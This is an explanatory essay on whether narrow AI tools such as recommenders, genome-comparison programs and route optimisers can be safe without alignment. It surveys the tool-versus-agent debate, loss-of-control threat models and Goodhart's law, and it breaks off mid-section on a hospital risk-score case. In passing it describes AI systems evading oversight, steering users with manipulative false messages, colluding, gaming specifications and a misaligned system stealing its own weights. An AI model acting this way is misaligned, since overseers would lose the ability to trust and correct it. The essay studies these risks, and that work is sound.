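# Which AI applications are considered safe without alignment: recommendation, scientific analysis and optimisation with human-set goals

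## What does it mean to call an AI application safe without alignment?

In AI research, alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. Nobody knows how to do this reliably for very capable systems, and some researchers think many applications don't need it. They usually give three examples. A recommender system picks out films, products or posts that a person is likely to choose, and that person decides whether to click. A genome-analysis program compares DNA sequences and marks where they match, and a biologist interprets the result. An optimiser searches for the best way to reach a goal that people have set, such as minimising the total length of delivery routes, and a dispatcher sends out the vans.

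(Biologists call the comparison of DNA strings "sequence alignment". The shared word is a coincidence.)

In all three cases, a person decides whether to act on the AI's output. Whether that makes the application safe depends on what "safe" means, and people who write about AI disagree on this.

### Objectives, training and agents

Each of these systems has an objective, the quantity its builders want to maximise or minimise. For the delivery routes this might be total distance. In an older kind of optimiser, a programmer writes both the objective and the search procedure. Many newer systems instead learn from examples through deep learning, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes. The model consists of layers of simple connected units, and each connection has a strength called a weight. During training the model processes examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights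 when the outputs are wrong. After enough rounds the model scores well on its objective, although no programmer wrote the rules it follows. Training improves the score on the objective as written, and the algorithm has no access to anything the author intended but did not write down.

What people want is often hard to measure. A film service would presumably like its subscribers to enjoy their evenings, but it can only count clicks and minutes watched. A measurable quantity that stands in for what people care about is called a proxy. Distance driven is a fairly close proxy for what a delivery firm wants, closer than clicks are for what a viewer wants.

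A narrow system does one kind of task and has little ability outside it. The standard example is chess, which is also the one used in the glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than a hundred contributors. A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, can do many kinds of task. The line between them is less clear than the chess example suggests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, as general-purpose, though many biologists would call it a specialised tool. The report's reason is that users can adapt such models to other tasks, including predicting how proteins interact, finding where small molecules bind and designing cyclic peptides.

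An agent is a system that chooses and carries out actions over many steps to reach a goal. The agents that now worry safety researchers create files, act on websites and delegate work to other agents, with little or no human oversight. Whether a system is narrow is a separate question from whether it is an agent. A chess program is very narrow, yet it chooses move after move to win, while a general-purpose model that translates one paragraph and stops is not acting as an agent. For the route optimiser, the answer depends on how the firm uses it. It is a tool when a dispatcher reads its output, but if the firm connects it directly to self-driving vans, it becomes something closer to an agent, even though its objective and code stay the same.

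### Alignment is about aims, safety is about results

Alignment concerns a system's aims and safety concerns the effects of using it, so neither guarantees the other. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) defines a system, roughly, as aligned when it is "trying" to behave as some human intends, and as safe to the extent that it is unlikely to contribute to unplanned, undesirable harm.

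A pocket calculator is an obvious example of safety without alignment. It has no values and no representation of its owner's goals, yet it is about as safe as a machine can be. A system can also be aligned but unsafe. Suppose a care robot aims to help a patient out of bed, as its designers hoped, but drops him because it misjudges his weight. A stronger grip or a more cautious rule about lifting would have helped, but better alignment would not have.

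Khlaaf (2023), a safety engineer, argues in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that value alignment is a kind of system requirement, a statement of what a system should do to satisfy somebody's needs. (Value alignment is a stronger aim than alignment, because it requires the system itself to act on human values, including in situations nobody specified.) Safety, in this account, starts from the harm a system may do to others, including harm it does while meeting its requirements. For an automated car, one system requirement is to move into the right lane for its next turn. A car could do this every time and still push motorcyclists off the road, so it also needs a safety requirement. In Khlaaf's example, the car must not cross a lane boundary if doing so would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to accelerate, brake or corner at more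 than 2 metres per second squared.

Khlaaf directs this argument at AI developers who treat a system's meeting its intent as proof that it is safe. But if meeting intent and being safe are separate, an engineer can also sometimes establish that a system is safe without asking about its values. For this, Khlaaf borrows a concept from automated driving called the operational design domain, which describes the specific conditions in which the system should behave properly. An assessor can then list what might go wrong under those conditions. Khlaaf considers risk assessment intractable for general models with no stated domain, because they have too many possible applications. This favours narrow systems, but only while people keep them within the conditions described.

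Calling an AI system safe is different from saying it solves the alignment problem. The forum post *Which possible AI systems are relatively safe?* lists design properties that seem to lower risk at a given level of capability, including having humans in the loop, building a system out of separable narrow tools, and leaving out dangerous abilities such as weapon-building. These properties limit what a system can do or help people catch bad outputs, but they don't give it good aims. The list also includes a lack of situational awareness, meaning a system's information about itself and the circumstances in which it is running. Without that information, a system is less able to deceive its operators, but it also lacks facts it would need to act well on its own.

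Human review protects people only while the reviewer can judge the output. A dispatcher can see that a route through a closed tunnel is wrong, but she would be much less able to judge a plan from a system whose models of logistics and of dispatchers were far better than hers. A finding that an application is safe without alignment therefore applies to that application in that use, and it gives little guidance on how to build a capable general agent safely.

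The mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote in 1960 that if we use a machine "with whose operation we cannot interfere effectively", we had better be sure of the purpose we put into it. People often quote this as a general warning about AI, but the case for narrow applications depends heavily on people being able to interfere with them effectively. *Safety without alignment* (2023) starts from Wiener's warning and disputes it on other grounds. It argues that there is no practical reason to shackle AI with human values, and seeks mathematically certain guarantees of safety instead. That project is much more ambitious than the claim that recommenders and genome tools are safe without alignment, although the phrase "safety without alignment" describes both.

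### Four ways of doing harm

It is useful to sort harms by what would prevent them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), from Google DeepMind, sorts them this way into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. For narrow applications, a slightly different division works better: error, a wrong objective, misuse and loss of control.

**Error** means that the system fails at its task. For example, a genome program overlooks a mutation that causes disease, and a doctor sends the patient home. Shah and colleagues describe an AI agent that runs a power grid, has no information that a transmission line needs maintenance, and causes a blackout by overloading it. Familiar remedies include testing, gradual deployment, automatic checks on actions, and keeping the system away from situations with extreme stakes. Shah and colleagues expect severe harm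 from mistakes to be much less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment, partly because they reserve "severe" for harm to humanity on a significant scale. The missed mutation falls far below that threshold, even if it kills the patient.

A wrong objective does harm when the system achieves it. A route optimiser that minimises distance sends lorries past a primary school at half past eight, because nobody included the school in the objective. Ordinary testing may never reveal this, since the program meets its specification. Systems engineers would say that the optimiser passes verification ("did I build the system right?") but fails validation ("did I build the right system?"), a distinction that *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* adopts.

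This kind of harm is hard to classify in the DeepMind scheme. Shah and colleagues define misalignment as a system knowingly causing harm against its developer's intent. They use "knowingly" very broadly, but it is hard to see what a formula that ranks films by expected clicks could know, and its developer may have wanted that ranking. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* takes the relevant intent to be the developer's and notes that this leaves out conflicts between developers and everyone else. Some of the harm probably belongs under structural risks, which arise from interactions among many people, organisations or AI systems and could not have been prevented by changing only one of them.

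**Misuse** is harm caused by a person who uses a working system for a harmful purpose. Alignment may increase this risk, because a system that faithfully pursues its user's goals will also pursue harmful ones. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that aligned artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the broad abilities of a human, would create a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse. They argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase that risk, although they think other approaches could in principle avoid the tradeoff. A narrow tool that works can also be misused, even if it has no goals of its own.

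Some definitions of safety exclude misuse. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025), for instance, defines AI safety as the avoidance of *unintended* harm. That may be a sensible way to divide up research, but it is a poor guide to deciding whether to release an application.

**Loss of control** means that people can no longer correct or stop a system. *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term only for scenarios in which general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. For this to happen, a system would need capabilities to undermine control, such as evading oversight and carrying out long plans. It would also need a propensity to use them that way and a deployment that gave it the opportunity. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. Some consider such scenarios implausible, while others consider human extinction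 a real possibility.

The same work distinguishes this active loss of control from a passive kind, in which people come to rely on AI for so many decisions that they gradually lose control. A route optimiser that could never resist its dispatcher might still contribute to the passive kind if, after two years of good routes, she stopped checking them. From here on, "loss of control" means the active kind, and gradual over-reliance counts as one of the other harms.

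These kinds of harm overlap. Shah and colleagues say the categories in their own list do too, and give the example of a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help it steal its own weights.

### A weak reading and a strong one

"Safe without alignment" can mean two things. In the weak sense, the application will not lead to a loss of control. In the strong sense, it will not do serious harm of any kind, whether through error, a wrong objective, misuse or loss of control. An application that is safe in the strong sense is also safe in the weak sense, but not vice versa.

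The same split exists among AI safety researchers. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) distinguish a "Safety Conception", which counts any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems as AI safety research, from a "Catastrophic Conception", on which the research deals only or mainly with catastrophes from future systems. They find that many researchers define AI safety broadly but work with the catastrophic definition in practice. They argue for the broad definition, partly because it explains what the various research programmes have in common and partly because excluding work on bias or privacy gives the people who do it less influence when governments ask for advice.

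The weak reading is even narrower than the Catastrophic Conception. If terrorists used a biology tool that follows instructions to design a pathogen, the result could be a catastrophe without any loss of control, and the tool would still count as safe under the weak reading. This is a serious gap for anyone who relies on that reading alone in the life sciences.

More ordinary cases show the same thing. In 2018 a self-driving test car struck and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, after engineers had disabled its emergency braking because it was oversensitive. A self-driving car is a narrow system by most definitions, and people could still switch this one off, so it was safe in the weak sense but not in the strong one.

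Advocates of narrow AI do not necessarily deny this. The essay *We don't need AGI for an amazing future* grants that narrow AI can lead to bad outcomes in many ways and calls for safety regimes, security measures and regulation. It argues that these problems "seem much more manageable" compared with a superintelligent AGI. That seems right, since people can repair or withdraw a system they still control, but somebody first has to notice the harm and have a reason to act on it.

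The strong reading cannot require that an application never contribute to harm, because no tool meets that standard. A nurse who mistypes a number into a calculator can give a fatal dose. Under Khlaaf's definition of risk, assessors judge a hazard by how severe it would be and how probable it is. An application is therefore safe in the strong sense if serious harm is unlikely in the conditions where people actually use it. How unlikely the harm must be depends on how often the application is used. A one-in-a-million chance of harm per use may never matter for a laboratory program that runs a few hundred times a year, but for a recommender that makes a billion selections a day, it comes to about a thousand cases daily. The genome program, the optimiser and the recommender each need a separate test against both readings, and the results may differ.

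## Why do some researchers hold that narrow systems need no alignment?

People who call narrow systems safe don't usually claim that these systems have good objectives. They claim that a bad objective can do only limited damage in a narrow system, and that somebody will be there to repair it. The argument has four premises:

1. The system's abilities stop at the edge of its domain.
2. It can take few actions.
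3. A person stands between its output and any consequence.
4. People can see its errors and correct them.

If all four premises are true, it hardly matters whether the system's aims match anyone's intentions. But few authors rely on all four, and the main versions of the argument differ mostly in which premise they drop.

### What each premise contributes

Limited abilities protect against loss of control. If a system is incapable of undermining human control, it matters much less whether it has a propensity to do so, which is what alignment would remove. A program that compares DNA sequences has no information about passwords, off switches or the biologist at the keyboard, so even a badly written objective could not lead it to plan to deceive her. Without this premise, the other three would have to hold even for a system that may predict its reviewer's reactions better than the reviewer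 can predict its outputs.

Restricting a system's actions reduces its opportunities to cause harm. An optimiser that can only print a list of routes cannot steer a van off the road. If the firm connects it to the vans, it still lacks the knowledge to plot against anyone, but its mistakes now take effect before anyone has read the routes. It stays safe in the weak sense, with no loss of control, but becomes less safe in the strong sense.

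The person who reviews the system's output supplies what the objective leaves out. The dispatcher knows about the primary school, even though nobody wrote it into the optimiser. Without her, the lorries' routes would depend on the objective alone. However, neither her review nor the other premises protect against misuse, because someone who wants to hurt people with a working tool will review its output carefully and approve it.

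A firm can start with an imperfect objective and improve it if people notice the errors in time to correct them. A driver who loses an hour to a bad route complains the same afternoon, whereas a patient may die because of a missed mutation before anyone finds the fault.

### Karnofsky's tool AI

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained why he would not recommend donating to the Singularity Institute. The Institute expected someone to eventually build an AGI far more capable than people. It wanted to find a way to give such a system a "Friendly" utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes that agrees reasonably well with what humans want.

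Karnofsky put the chance of catastrophe from switching on such a system above 90%, even if a hundred of the world's best-qualified people had checked the design. He admitted he had no tight argument for this, but he believed that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and adjust them along the way.

He proposed building tools instead, and his example was Google Maps. It scores possible routes on things like distance and traffic, then displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can ignore it or change the settings.

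In Karnofsky's account, a tool and an agent both begin by calculating which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a fixed set of data D. An agent then executes A, while a tool displays A with its likely intermediate outcomes and other actions that scored well. If the calculation is a separate part of the code, programmers can choose whether the software executes A or displays it. Karnofsky believed that most or all modern software separates the calculation in this way. IBM's quiz-playing program Watson, for instance, could list its candidate answers with their scores.

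The tool isn't instructed to make P high in the world. It might misinterpret a question and rank a poor option first, but Karnofsky saw no reason to expect it to trick anyone. If it needed more data, it could list what to collect and why, and people could decide whether to collect it.

Karnofsky's claim is much stronger than the one about narrow systems, because he thought that even an AGI could run as a tool. He therefore gave up the premise of limited abilities and relied on the other three.

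### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Institute, answered that the word "tool" sounds reassuring, but nobody had yet written down the mathematics it stands for. He focused on how the tool would explain its plan. A map program can show its route as a line on a screen, but an AGI's plan might have thousands of parts, and the program needs a rule for choosing which to mention. One candidate is to pick the explanation that brings the user's beliefs closest to the truth. A program that follows this rule has to predict how each message will change the user's beliefs and select messages by that effect.

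Other rules fail in different ways. In an example Yudkowsky took from a reader, a patient asks a system for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system replies that he will certainly die soon. He despairs and ends his life, which eliminates the disease at no cost.

Yudkowsky also gave examples of answers that a human reviewer could not judge. If you ask the chess computer Deep Blue why it wants to move a pawn, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible move sequences. If a system offers a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer, a biologist may be unable to confirm by her own reasoning that the protein will fold as predicted.

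Yudkowsky also pointed out that planners rarely examine every option. A* search, a common method for finding routes, gives each junction *n* the score *f(n) = g(n) + h(n)*, where *g(n)* is the travel time to that junction and *h(n)* is an estimate of the time remaining. It explores the junctions with the lowest scores first. If the estimate is never too high, A* finds the fastest route. Multiplying *h(n)* by a weight *w* greater than 1 speeds up the search, but the resulting route may take up to *w* times as long as the fastest one. With a weight of 1.2, a planner might return a 72-minute route when a 60-minute one exists.

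That loss is small and has a known limit. Nobody has a comparable limit for a question like how to cure a disease, where the answer depends on both the objective and which plans the algorithm happens to generate most easily.

I think these objections weaken the case for tool AGI far more than the case for Google Maps. A route planner has no model of the driver's mind to exploit, and the driver can see where the road goes. One commenter on Karnofsky's post *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* similarly argues that driving directions are probably fine, but that people who follow big, complicated plans without understanding them could unknowingly help a system take over the world. Another commenter rejects the idea that calling a system a tool makes its mathematics much easier to get right, but does not deny that tools have some safety advantage. Tool mode seems to protect people best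 when the tool is also narrow.

Karnofsky later trusted the distinction less. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he wrote that he had once taken it as a likely reason why AI experts seemed unconcerned about the Institute's warnings. After getting to know the field better, he concluded that there was no established group of experts on these risks. Open Philanthropy's longer *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* gives his technical reasons. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding the results of its behaviour, might make an effective agent easier and faster to build than an effective tool. It also seemed extremely hard to make deep learning systems as transparent as he had hoped.

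Those are mostly doubts about whether people can build powerful tools, and they give little reason to think an existing tool is unsafe. Karnofsky still thought the approach had some potential.

### Drexler's bounded services

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) places the limits on the system's task rather than its knowledge. It describes advanced AI as a growing collection of services, such as translation, image recognition and engineering design. Together, these services could do everything people might want from an AGI, including developing new services, without any single agent pursuing its own goals across all of them.

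Drexler's main example of a safe service is language translation. The system receives a text, translates it and stops. It might translate better if it had deep knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry, perhaps more than any human has. But Drexler argued that if its developers optimise it for quality and efficiency, it will use its computation to apply that knowledge to the translation, because any computation used for long-term planning would be wasted.

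He also separated the development of a system from its use. A translation service doesn't need the machinery for building AI systems and doesn't need to change itself while it runs. Developers can therefore test a stable product extensively before releasing it, which supports the premise that people can find and correct errors.

Drexler also addressed the worry about manipulative advice, by distinguishing between optimising for results and optimising for results *given* an action. Suppose a route optimiser rates each message to the dispatcher by how quickly the vans arrive after she reads it. A false warning about roadworks would score well if it steered her to a faster road. Now suppose the optimiser rates each route by how quickly the vans would arrive if they took it. The false warning would not improve the score, because persuading the dispatcher is no longer part of it. This seems to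 me a better safeguard than calling the system a tool, because it specifies what the objective must leave out. Drexler conceded that competition might still favour systems that produce "perversely appealing messages".

The weaker part of Drexler's case is his claim that broad knowledge need not lead to strategic behaviour. It sometimes might, and he called for further study of how to prevent agent-like behaviour from emerging. He also listed risks that don't depend on such behaviour: AI services could empower bad actors, help people build dangerous AGI agents, and make seductive and addictive applications easier to produce.

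### Aguirre's three properties

The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, argued for halting the development of AGI and building tools instead. He attributed the danger to the combination of three properties: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). A system with all three at or above the level of top human experts could replace people wholesale, and Aguirre thought a superhuman one would be impossible to control.

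In the chapter *Engineering the future*, Aguirre gave examples of the least problematic systems. A bot that bids in auctions is autonomous, but it is neither general nor especially capable. A small language model is general without being autonomous or very capable. AlphaGo, which beat leading human players at the board game Go, is extremely capable but narrow and easy to control. Systems with two of the three properties (autonomy, generality and high capability) are more useful and riskier, and Aguirre thought they would take major efforts to manage.

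So Aguirre doesn't require every tool to be narrow. Low autonomy or modest capability can substitute for narrowness, at least in principle. He warned in a footnote that pushing autonomy, generality or capability very hard usually increases the other two, and that it may be difficult to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. He also noted that a task can be less narrow than it sounds. A car, for example, needs extensive knowledge of the world to drive reliably enough.

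Aguirre wrote that being more of a tool means only that a system isn't inherently unsafe, not that it is inherently safe. He compared a chainsaw with a pet tiger. A chainsaw can cut off a leg, but it does not decide to. People know roughly which precautions to take with it, whereas precautions with a tiger have to account for what the tiger wants.

His list of harms that tools could still do is long:

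- They could give a person of ill intent the skills of a team of chemists, without the need to find, pay and persuade the chemists.
- They could impersonate people, which makes scams more effective and public debate less trustworthy.
- They could displace workers and increase inequality, and institutions could use them where they don't belong, for instance in judicial matters.
- They could capture attention and manipulate people. Aguirre observed that companies already use AI heavily in addictive feeds, and he expected them to move on to content customised for one person's compulsive use.

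When asked whether people could manage all this, Aguirre answered "maybe". He wanted autonomous tools to come with guarantees that limit what they can do, and by a guarantee he meant a probability and a reason to believe it. That standard is demanding, and safety in the strong sense requires this sort of evidence, because an argument about autonomy and generality doesn't show how often a tool injures someone.

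### Narrow agents

Some narrow systems act without waiting for a person. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues argue against building general-purpose agents in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025). The paper mainly proposes a broad system that explains the world and answers questions but has no goals. It also briefly discusses making agents safer by restricting their intelligence. Developers can do this by training a system on limited data for one task, or by distilling a general model, which means training a smaller one to reproduce part of what it does.

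They concluded that such agents "might be operated safely" if the limits on their capabilities make the risk of losing control small enough, but said that nobody can entirely eliminate the risks of agency, even in a narrow system. They would also limit a driving system to driving and a drug-discovery system to operating its laboratory equipment. A separate, trustworthy AI could check each proposed action for harm. Elsewhere they suggested shortening the period over which a system can plan.

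This version of the argument doesn't require a person to act on the system's output, and it relies heavily on the system having limited abilities and few available actions. It concerns only loss of control, so it could be correct even if a self-driving car hit pedestrians.

Bengio and colleagues added the caveat that narrow AIs could collude, so limits on each system may not restrict what they can do together. For example, one program might find weaknesses in software while another writes persuasive messages. Drexler was more optimistic, arguing that collusion is fragile even among superintelligent question-answering systems and that people can readily disrupt it. Today's genome comparison programs and route planners have no means of working out a joint plan, so collusion is hardly a concern for them.

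### Safe kinds and what happens when people combine them

Collusion would require something from the systems themselves, but people can also combine them on purpose. An exchange on an AI forum shows why this matters. One participant proposed three kinds of AI that developers could keep from causing a catastrophe with modest effort:

- systems that learn only to prove mathematical theorems;
- systems that learn to predict the world only by observing it;
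- systems that optimise a clearly specified objective within a formal model, and never act in the world or receive feedback from it.

The participant wanted developers to keep the observers separate from the optimisers, because an optimiser connected to an observer can search for plans that would work in the real world. On its own, an observer can predict what will happen but has no goal, and an optimiser can search for the best plan only within the model somebody gives it. More broadly, the participant hypothesised that AI stays safe if developers never combine reinforcement learning with the ability to manipulate people or hack computers.

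Another participant replied that someone would connect the two systems. If two systems are dangerous together, releasing both to the public is dangerous, and a few lines of code may be enough to join them. They cited AutoGPT, a program that turns a question-answering language model into a crude agent by calling it repeatedly. Keeping the systems from the public would prevent this but make them less useful. The original participant largely accepted the point and suggested that an international agency might have to hold most of the world's computing power and vet every experiment.

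The reply shows that even well-chosen limits on a system stop protecting people once somebody connects it to something else, though not that a theorem prover is dangerous by itself. How much this matters depends on what the components can do. Joining a route planner to a genome comparison program, for example, adds no abilities beyond those the two programs already had.

### Which of the three applications would they accept?

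None of these authors assessed all three of the usual examples, so their verdicts are partly inferred. Genome comparison is the easiest case. Like Karnofsky's tool, a genome comparison program displays a result, which a biologist can use or discard. Its task is as bounded as translation, Drexler's example. Aguirre wanted biologists and medical researchers to have powerful tools, and Bengio and colleagues listed specialised medical and scientific systems as examples of narrow AI. On the forum list, a program that finds the best match between two strings under a fixed scoring rule would count as a formal optimiser.

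They would probably all accept the route optimiser too, as long as a dispatcher reads its output. If it were connected directly to the vans, it would no longer be a tool in Karnofsky's sense, and it would no longer belong on the forum list because it would be acting in the world. Bengio and colleagues might still accept it as a narrow agent if its actions were limited to driving.

Researchers who hold this view disagree about recommenders. A recommender seems to fit Karnofsky's definition of a tool because it scores options and displays the best ones, and he counted Google Search as a tool. But a tool in his sense also shows its reasoning and the alternatives, which a video feed generally doesn't. Showing the reasoning may also be difficult. The winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a competition to predict how people would rate films, blended 107 algorithms, so it would be hard to explain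 any particular prediction.

Drexler and Aguirre would presumably allow recommenders, but both warned about addictive uses. A recommender with limited enough abilities would pass Bengio and colleagues' test, because the test concerns only loss of control. The forum list would exclude a recommender that learns from clicks, because it gets constant feedback from the world in the form of people's reactions to what it has just shown them.

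## When is an objective well specified?

An objective is well specified if its best solution, within the constraints people have set, is acceptable to everyone it affects. The best solution matters because that is what an optimiser searches for. For example, a delivery firm's formula may rank ordinary routes sensibly but give its top score to a route that passes a school at half past eight, when children are arriving.

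The value people want from an output, *V*, and the score the system measures, *U*, can agree closely on ordinary outputs but diverge on those that score highest. This is Goodhart's law, named after Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it to control something.

### Four ways for a measure to fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways in which optimising *U* can break its connection with *V*. The simplest, called regressional, occurs because a score usually contains some error, so whoever picks the highest score picks partly for error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. Height helps, but the tallest candidate is probably not the best player.

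In the extremal variant, high scores occur in conditions where nobody has checked the measure. For example, a wind gauge may read too low above the speeds it was built for, so its readings would predict storm damage well on most days but badly in the worst storms. *Embedded Agency* considers extremal error harder to anticipate than regressional error, because behaviour changes sharply as a system scales up.

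The causal variant occurs when acting on the measure changes how it relates to the goal. An engineer who uses a map of wind speeds to place windmills may put so many in one valley that they slow the wind there. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from language models. Informative answers tend to be better and longer, so a model trained to score answers may learn to reward length. Choosing answers that it scores highly then produces longer answers that are no better.

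In the adversarial variant, someone else exploits the measure. British authorities in colonial India supposedly paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. Programs that search for high scores can also find loopholes in the scoring rule, which researchers call specification gaming.

### The best of a thousand

The regressional variant is simple to calculate. Suppose a firm tests 1,000 job applicants. Each applicant's test score is *U = V + noise*, where *V* is real ability and the noise is luck on the day. *V* and the noise are independent, and both follow a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1).

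1. Variances of independent quantities add, so *U* has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41.
2. The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 3.24. The top test score is therefore about 3.24 × 1.41, or 4.6.
3. Ability and luck vary equally, so on average each accounts for half of any score. The top scorer's ability is about 2.3.
4. If the firm could see ability directly, it would hire someone at about 3.2.

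The firm still does well, since an ability of 2.3 exceeds that of roughly 99% of applicants. But the score overstates her ability by a factor of two, and the firm has missed a better candidate.

A firm that knows how large the noise is can correct its expectations by halving every score. *Embedded Agency* calls regressional error the easiest kind to beat, because Bayes' rule gives this correction. Halving all the scores leaves their order unchanged, though, so the firm hires the same person but has a more accurate expectation of her work.

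With noise like this, more selection keeps helping. The best of a million applicants would score about 6.9 and have an ability of about 3.4. This benefit depends on the shape of the noise. Under a standard normal distribution, an error above 5 occurs about once in 3.5 million draws, but real measurements also contain errors from misplaced decimal points and broken sensors. Suppose a clerk's mistake adds 100 points to one randomly chosen applicant's score. That applicant comes top, and her expected ability is 0, the same as if the firm had chosen someone at random.

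*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves a general version of this. It assumes that the error is independent of *V* and heavy-tailed, meaning roughly that huge errors are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. It also assumes that extreme values of *V* are sufficiently rarer than extreme errors. A moderate pass mark for *U* raises the average *V* of the candidates who pass, but as the mark rises without limit, that average falls back to the average of all candidates.

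El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak law, where over-optimising the measure is useless, from a strong law, where it is harmful. They prove that the tail of the error, meaning the discrepancy between measure and goal, determines which law applies. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) also describes a benign case. If the true value *V* has a heavier tail than the error, a very high score probably reflects a very high *V*, and optimisation remains useful. At the other extreme, the expected value of *V* can fall without limit.

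That last outcome is impossible when the error is independent of *V*, because selection then does at least as well on average as a random pick. It can happen only when the largest errors come with bad results, as when the applicants who cheat on the test are also the worst employees.

This makes a measure difficult to validate. A few hundred ordinary cases can show that *U* and *V* usually agree, but they will seldom include the rare errors that matter under hard optimisation.

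### What happens to the things an objective leaves out

Sometimes *U* omits part of *V*, as the route optimiser's objective omitted the school. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out when such an omission is harmful.

Their model describes the world as a list of attributes, and people want more of each. The machine's objective includes only some of them. The attributes compete for limited resources, so beyond a certain point nobody can raise one without lowering another. The machine maximises its objective, which nobody changes along the way.

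Suppose the machine settles in a state where some attribute omitted from its objective is still above its minimum. This can't be its best state, because it could score higher by lowering that attribute slightly and spending the freed resources on one that the objective includes. In the best state, every omitted attribute is therefore at its minimum. This happens even if the machine isn't hostile, as long as it has a use for the resources.

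An example shows how *V* changes on the way there. A clinic has 100 nurse-hours a week to divide between new patients and follow-up visits. The benefit of each activity is the square root of the hours spent on it, so each extra hour adds less benefit than the last. The clinic starts with 20 hours for new patients and 80 for follow-up, and its scheduling program maximises the number of new patients.

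| Hours for new patients | Hours for follow-up | Total benefit (*V*) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 13.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 |

The program helps at first, because the clinic had been seeing too few new patients. After the midpoint it does harm, and the clinic ends up worse off than when it started, even though the program's score rises throughout. A manager who reviewed the program in its first month would have concluded that it worked.

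The loss stops at 10.0 because hours cannot fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give conditions under which the loss can be arbitrarily large. Loosely, changing the world too much in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. *V* then eventually drops below any given level, whichever incomplete objective people choose and whatever search method the machine uses.

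The theorem is about the limit of optimisation, and many real programs stop well before it. The clinic would have gained from a program that moved 30 hours and then stopped. The theorem also depends on attributes competing for resources. If an omitted attribute shares no resources with the measured ones, lowering it doesn't improve the program's score, although the program could still lower it by accident.

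Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The first is to require the machine to keep every omitted attribute unchanged. If the objective also values the measured attributes correctly, any gain in *U* is then a gain in *V*. This is hard to do when there are many omitted attributes and some are unknown. It can also block improvements. In the clinic, all 100 hours are in use, so a program that may not change follow-up cannot change anything.

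The other remedy is to have a person review the results regularly and either revise the objective or switch the machine off. Regular review alone does not guarantee safety, because in the worst case the machine wrecks an omitted attribute for a tiny gain before the first review, and the only safe choice is never to run it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the machine is efficient, meaning that it reduces omitted attributes only as needed to increase measured ones.

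The person can then have the objective reward whichever attributes currently add the most value per unit of resource. When new patients get 20 hours and follow-up gets 80, one more hour for new patients is worth twice as much as one more hour of follow-up, so the clinic's manager rewards new patients. At 50 hours each, the two are worth the same and she stops. For the guarantee to hold, the machine must change things slowly enough for her to react, and it must not make it harder for her to adjust the objective. She must also be able to see how follow-up is going, even though the program's score leaves it out.

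Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state in the model. The authors acknowledge that each is hard to implement.

### Five conditions

None of these authors gives a checklist for deciding whether an application is safe. Taken together, their results suggest five conditions:

1. **The objective and its constraints cover what matters to the people affected.** Otherwise, optimisation can use up whatever they leave out.
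2. **A separate checker exists.** It tests outputs for *V* by some route that does not share the errors in *U*.
3. **The output does not change what the system measures.** If it does, past agreement between *U* and *V* says little about the future.
4. **The system can take few actions.** It then has fewer ways to reach extreme states or to disturb things nobody mentioned.
5. **People notice failures and can reverse them.** Correcting an objective over time works only if the harm done between corrections is small.

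Strictly, only the first condition describes a well-specified objective, and the third keeps it well specified. The other three limit the damage when the objective is wrong, but none of the five prevents misuse.

The job applicant example shows how much a checker can add. Suppose the firm gives each of the ten highest scorers a long work trial that reveals her true ability. The best of those ten will have an ability of about 3.0 on average, compared with 2.3 if the firm uses the test alone and 3.2 if it gives all 1,000 applicants a trial. A second test with the same flaw would add much less, because if both tests reward a good memory, people with good memories will pass both.

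### A health-care tool that predicted cost

Many American hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* notes that these programmes have limited capacity. Hospitals therefore use software to choose which patients get a place. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million people a year in the United States.

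Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined a widely used commercial tool in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). Here *V* is a patient's need for care, and the tool's *U* is the predicted cost of the patient's care in the coming year, based on the previous year's insurance claims. This choice seemed reasonable because sicker patients cost more on average, insurers record costs precisely, and the programme was partly meant to save money.

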